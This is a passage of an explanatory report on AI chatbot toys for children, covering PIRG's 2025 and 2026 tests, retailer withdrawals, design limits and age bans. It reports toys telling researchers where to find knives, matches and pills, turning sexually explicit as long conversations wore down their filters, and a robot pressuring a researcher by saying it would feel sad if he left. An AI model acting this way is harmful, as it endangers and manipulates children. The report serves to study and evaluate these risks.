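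Age checks create their own privacy risks. OpenAI says that Persona deletes a user's selfie or ID within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) warns that smaller companies have weaker reasons to protect such data and may be tempted to use it for advertising. It calls for outside auditors to test OpenAI's age prediction. A better classifier could mean fewer adults have to prove their age, but it might do so by analysing everyone's conversations more closely, including children's.

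## AI toys and limits on what children may use

A small toy company may not have the staff and account records needed for age prediction and parental alerts. It can still connect a teddy bear to a capable language model, because it can rent access to one over the internet. The toy records what the child says, sends it to a server and speaks the model's reply.

As model prices fall, companies can afford to run more capable models in toys. Suppose a toy replies to a child 60 times a day, and for each reply the model reads 1,500 tokens of instructions and recent conversation and writes 60. Over 30 days it reads 2.7 million tokens and writes 108,000. At $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the model costs the company $7.83 a month. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the toy company FoloToy was introducing a subscription at $4.90 a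 month, which would not cover that cost. If the price of an equally good model fell by 90%, the model would cost 78 cents a month, leaving $4.12 of the subscription for other costs and profit.

Safety work doesn't get cheaper in the same way. A tester who costs $100,000 a year adds $20 to the cost of each toy if the company sells 5,000 a year, but two cents if it sells 5 million. China alone has more than 1,500 AI toy companies, according to Murray and colleagues, and many of them probably sell closer to 5,000 toys a year than 5 million.

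### From the model developer to the child

Several companies and people share control over what a toy says.

| | Model developer | Toy maker | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Carries it out | Chooses which model to use | Usually has no say |
| Instructions | Sets rules for business customers | Writes the toy's instructions | May be able to enter the child's age |
| Filters | May offer them | Decides whether to use them | Usually has no say |
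| Updates | Releases and retires models | Decides when to switch and what to retest | May not know that anything changed |

OpenAI requires companies that use its models to keep minors safe. It told the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, that it monitors its services for violations and gives these companies some tools for detecting harmful content. The group's report, *Trouble in Toyland*, found it unclear whether toy makers used those tools or were required to.

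AI developers' age limits mostly apply to their own chatbots. According to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek bar children under 13 from their main chatbots, while Anthropic sets the limit at 18 but lets children use versions with added safeguards. To test how easily a toy maker could get round such limits, PIRG signed up as a developer with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and met "no substantive vetting", *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa) adds that the major companies asked for only an email address and a credit card, and that PIRG's researchers built chatbots for an imaginary teddy bear in 15 minutes.

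PIRG also found sellers advertising more than two dozen toys as running on leading models. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps sell a toy. Parents and shops usually can't check them.

### The 2025 tests

PIRG bought four toys for its 2025 report: Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model; FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot; and Robot MINI, which couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. The other three cost $99 to $199. Curio sold its rocket for ages 3 to 12 and Miko its robot for ages 5 to 10, while FoloToy gave no age range.

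The researchers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, drugs, violence and religion. They also tried to end conversations to see whether the toys would object. Where a toy had an age setting, they generally set it to 5.

All three working toys said where to find at least one dangerous object. Curio's rocket did so for plastic bags, Miko 3 for bags and matches, and Kumma for knives, pills, matches and bags. Kumma sometimes also advised the researchers to ask an adult.

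In short exchanges about mature topics, the toys mostly changed the subject or referred the child to an adult. In longer conversations that followed, lasting ten minutes to an hour, Curio's rocket kept to its limits, but Kumma became sexually explicit. After a researcher mentioned a single topic, Kumma discussed it in increasing detail and introduced sexual ideas of its own. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys' answers also varied between attempts, so the results are a sample of their behaviour and don't show how often they fail.

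Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a website. When Mistral Large was selected, it explained how to light a match. Curio's privacy policy listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that might receive a child's information, but didn't name the model the rocket used. Miko's packaging and product page didn't name a model either.

### The 2026 tests

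PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and helped researchers find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation continued.

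| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | Four, one of which barely worked | Seven |
| Sexually explicit toys | Kumma | AI Panda, Smart AI Bunny |
| Longer conversations | Kumma's safeguards failed; Curio's rocket kept its limits | Both failing toys got worse; Kumma cut off unsuitable topics |

One of three working toys became sexually explicit in the first report, and two of seven did in the second. These shares are similar, and the samples are too small and too different to show a trend. Toys that PIRG tested in both years are more informative. Kumma improved a great deal. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as 3, had already given explicit answers in a separate PIRG test in December 2025. Alilo promised a detailed review, but the toy failed again.

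Common Sense Media found similar problems when it tested the AI toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, a robot that PIRG had also tested. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the risk of AI toys "unacceptable". More than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026).

### Too much capability or too little protection

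PIRG didn't compare different models inside otherwise identical toys, so its tests can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards around it. But most of the evidence points to weak safeguards. Curio's rocket may have used an OpenAI model too, and it stayed within its limits in conversations where Kumma didn't. Some of Kumma's answers to the researchers would have been ordinary if given to an adult. GPT-4o was built for a general audience, and FoloToy was responsible for making its answers suitable for children.

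FoloToy's later improvement supports this explanation. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that by December 2025 Kumma was back on sale and no longer taught children about matches or sexual practices. FoloToy may have switched to a better model as well as changing its instructions and filters. Either way, the company fixed the worst failures within about a month, so it could probably have prevented them before selling the bear.

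Capability still made Kumma's failure possible, since a toy that plays recorded phrases can't develop a sexual theme over an hour. Other failures, however, came from too little capability. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game and began talking about the game. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* describes a BBC test in which a teddy apparently misheard a question about how babies are made and replied, "I can't help with killing you". Better speech recognition would make both mistakes rarer.

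The pessimistic argument therefore applies differently to toys than to leading chatbots. Companies could easily have predicted that a child might ask a toy bear about knives, but cheap access to capable models allowed them to sell toys without preparing for even such obvious questions.

### What makers and shops did

OpenAI suspended FoloToy one day after PIRG published its 2025 report, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma. An AI company can therefore disable a toy's model remotely, but OpenAI acted only after outsiders had found the problem. Futurism's *Model Behavior* describes a March 2026 report in which PIRG argued that leading AI companies still did little to check how developers used their models.

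Shops responded more strongly in 2026. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported on 20 November that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the two toys that failed. Three days later, a coalition of more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. By early December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko and Curio, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Amazon says brands must now get approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that eBay had not taken similar steps.

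Toys can return to sale after a retailer removes them. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) reports that a plush bunny reappeared on Amazon under a different seller 48 hours after the company took it down, and Amazon then removed it again. Removing listings also does nothing about toys children already have, so the coalition asked for warnings and refunds.

Approval before sale also has a weakness, because a toy maker can change the model, instructions or filters on its server after the toy has passed. A shop that checked the bear in October would know little about how it answers in December unless it required a new test after each change.

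### Giving children less than a general model

A talking bear doesn't need to discuss everything that GPT-4o can. If its maker removes abilities that a child doesn't need, the maker has fewer conversations to foresee, however capable the rented model becomes. There are several ways to do this.

The strictest limit on an AI toy is a fixed script. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, compared a child's words with a database of thousands of lines and played the best match. An editor who spends a minute on each line can check an 8,000-line script in about 133 hours, but no one can check everything a chatbot could say. Even with a script, the doll could play a cheerful line in reply to something serious. It also recorded children and remembered details about them, and Mattel withdrew it after a public backlash over hacking and privacy.

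A company could combine the two technologies by having a modern model choose among approved lines. The model's better understanding of the child would improve the choice, and the toy couldn't say anything an editor hadn't read. Such a toy would be duller, and its writers would have to include good answers for a child who is frightened or hurt.

Narrow subject limits let the model write its own replies, but only about a few subjects, such as animals or arithmetic. The designer lists what the toy is for, which is easier than listing everything that could go wrong. Instructions of this kind made GPT-4o-mini refuse 97% of MinorBench's unsuitable questions. But they work only if the model follows them, and a permitted subject can still lead to an unsafe one, since a toy that talks about cooking has to mention knives.

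Removing a toy's memory prevents the gradual build-up that got past Kumma's safeguards. In its normal mode, Miko 3 treated each question as a new conversation. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the robot couldn't answer. Murray and colleagues note that this might make the toy less engaging but limits the ways unsuitable topics can arise. It didn't stop Miko 3 from saying where to find matches, which takes only one question. It also didn't prevent emotional pressure. The robot told a researcher it would feel "very sad" if he went away. A toy without memory also can't connect two worrying remarks a child makes ten minutes apart.

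Makers can also use a model trained for children, such as KIDLlama. This keeps more of a chatbot's usefulness than the other limits do, but the maker has to trust that the training covers questions nobody tested. Training for safe answers may not settle whether a toy should act as a friend. Common Sense Media argues that a well-designed toy would avoid fostering emotional dependence and would add to human contact without replacing it, and that current products fail to do this.

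A toy that combined approved lines for emergencies, a short list of subjects and no memory would need far less testing than Kumma did. But companies have commercial reasons to leave these limits out. They can connect an existing general model to a toy in an afternoon, while adding limits takes extra work and may make the toy less fun than a competitor's.

### Limits by age

Some organisations think that no design is good enough for the youngest children. Common Sense Media (2026) advises parents not to give AI toy companions to children aged 5 and under, and to use extreme caution at ages 6 to 12. It also wants to ban AI companions in general for all minors, according to AFP's *AI companions present risks for young users, US watchdog warns* (2025).

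*When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reports that California is turning one such limit into law by pausing sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16. The pause begins on 1 January 2027 and applies regardless of how capable a toy's model is or whether anyone can predict what the toy will say. It does require deciding which products are toys for children. The coalition that wrote to Amazon found many listings that promoted toys for children as young as 3 but showed an age setting of 16 to 18. Some sellers may try to avoid the pause with such labels, so enforcement would also have to consider a toy's design and advertising.

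For chatbots, California has chosen stronger protections over a general ban. A law signed in September requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The second option avoids age checks, but adults would get a more restricted product.

Character.AI voluntarily went further in late 2025, ending open-ended chat for users under 18 while keeping more structured activities such as interactive stories. This removes the long, private conversations in which attachment can grow, and would still do so if the company adopted a much better model.

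Making ChatGPT adults-only would affect many more ordinary uses. McClain and colleagues found that far more American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork than for emotional support. A ban aimed mainly at teenagers seeking emotional support would also take a study tool from those who use it for schoolwork. The ban would also rely on age prediction, which in one test left users who said they were 13 on adult accounts for a week.

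### What children could lose

The best argument against age bans is that some children benefit from these products. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in English lessons for primary school children who spoke another language. They also mention early research in which chatbots adapted lessons to individual college students. Neither finding is about toys. The researchers they cite want systems built for particular educational goals, so this evidence is a stronger argument against a complete ban than against limiting products to narrow subjects.

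A ban can also push children towards something worse. Suppose that all the children using a protected chatbot lose access, and that a share m of them move to an unprotected one and talk to it just as much. The number of bad replies falls only if

m < (failure rate with protection) / (failure rate without protection).

SAFE-Teen reports failure rates of 24.9% with instructions for teenagers and 43.3% without them, a ratio of roughly 0.575. On those figures, banning teenagers from a chatbot with these instructions would reduce failures if fewer than about 58% of them moved to an unprotected one and the rest stopped using AI. If more moved, the teenagers would be worse off as a group.

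No one knows how large that share would be, but it should rise with age. A fifteen-year-old can give a false birth date or find another app in minutes. In the youth survey, 36% of 9-year-olds used AI, which suggests that many younger children also get round age limits, or that adults let them. A four-year-old whose parents don't buy a talking bear is much less likely to find a substitute alone. The case for keeping products away from children is therefore stronger for toys than for general chatbots, and strongest for the youngest children, who also have the least to gain from help with schoolwork.

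Waiting has a downside if the evidence doesn't improve in the meantime. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) warns that lawmakers face risks both from doing nothing and from adopting untested policies, and it notes a lack of independent safety testing. California's pause could help if researchers use it to agree on tests for toys, including hour-long conversations and retests after every model change. Otherwise, when sales resume, parents will be choosing among more capable toys with no better way to tell which ones have had their safety problems fixed.
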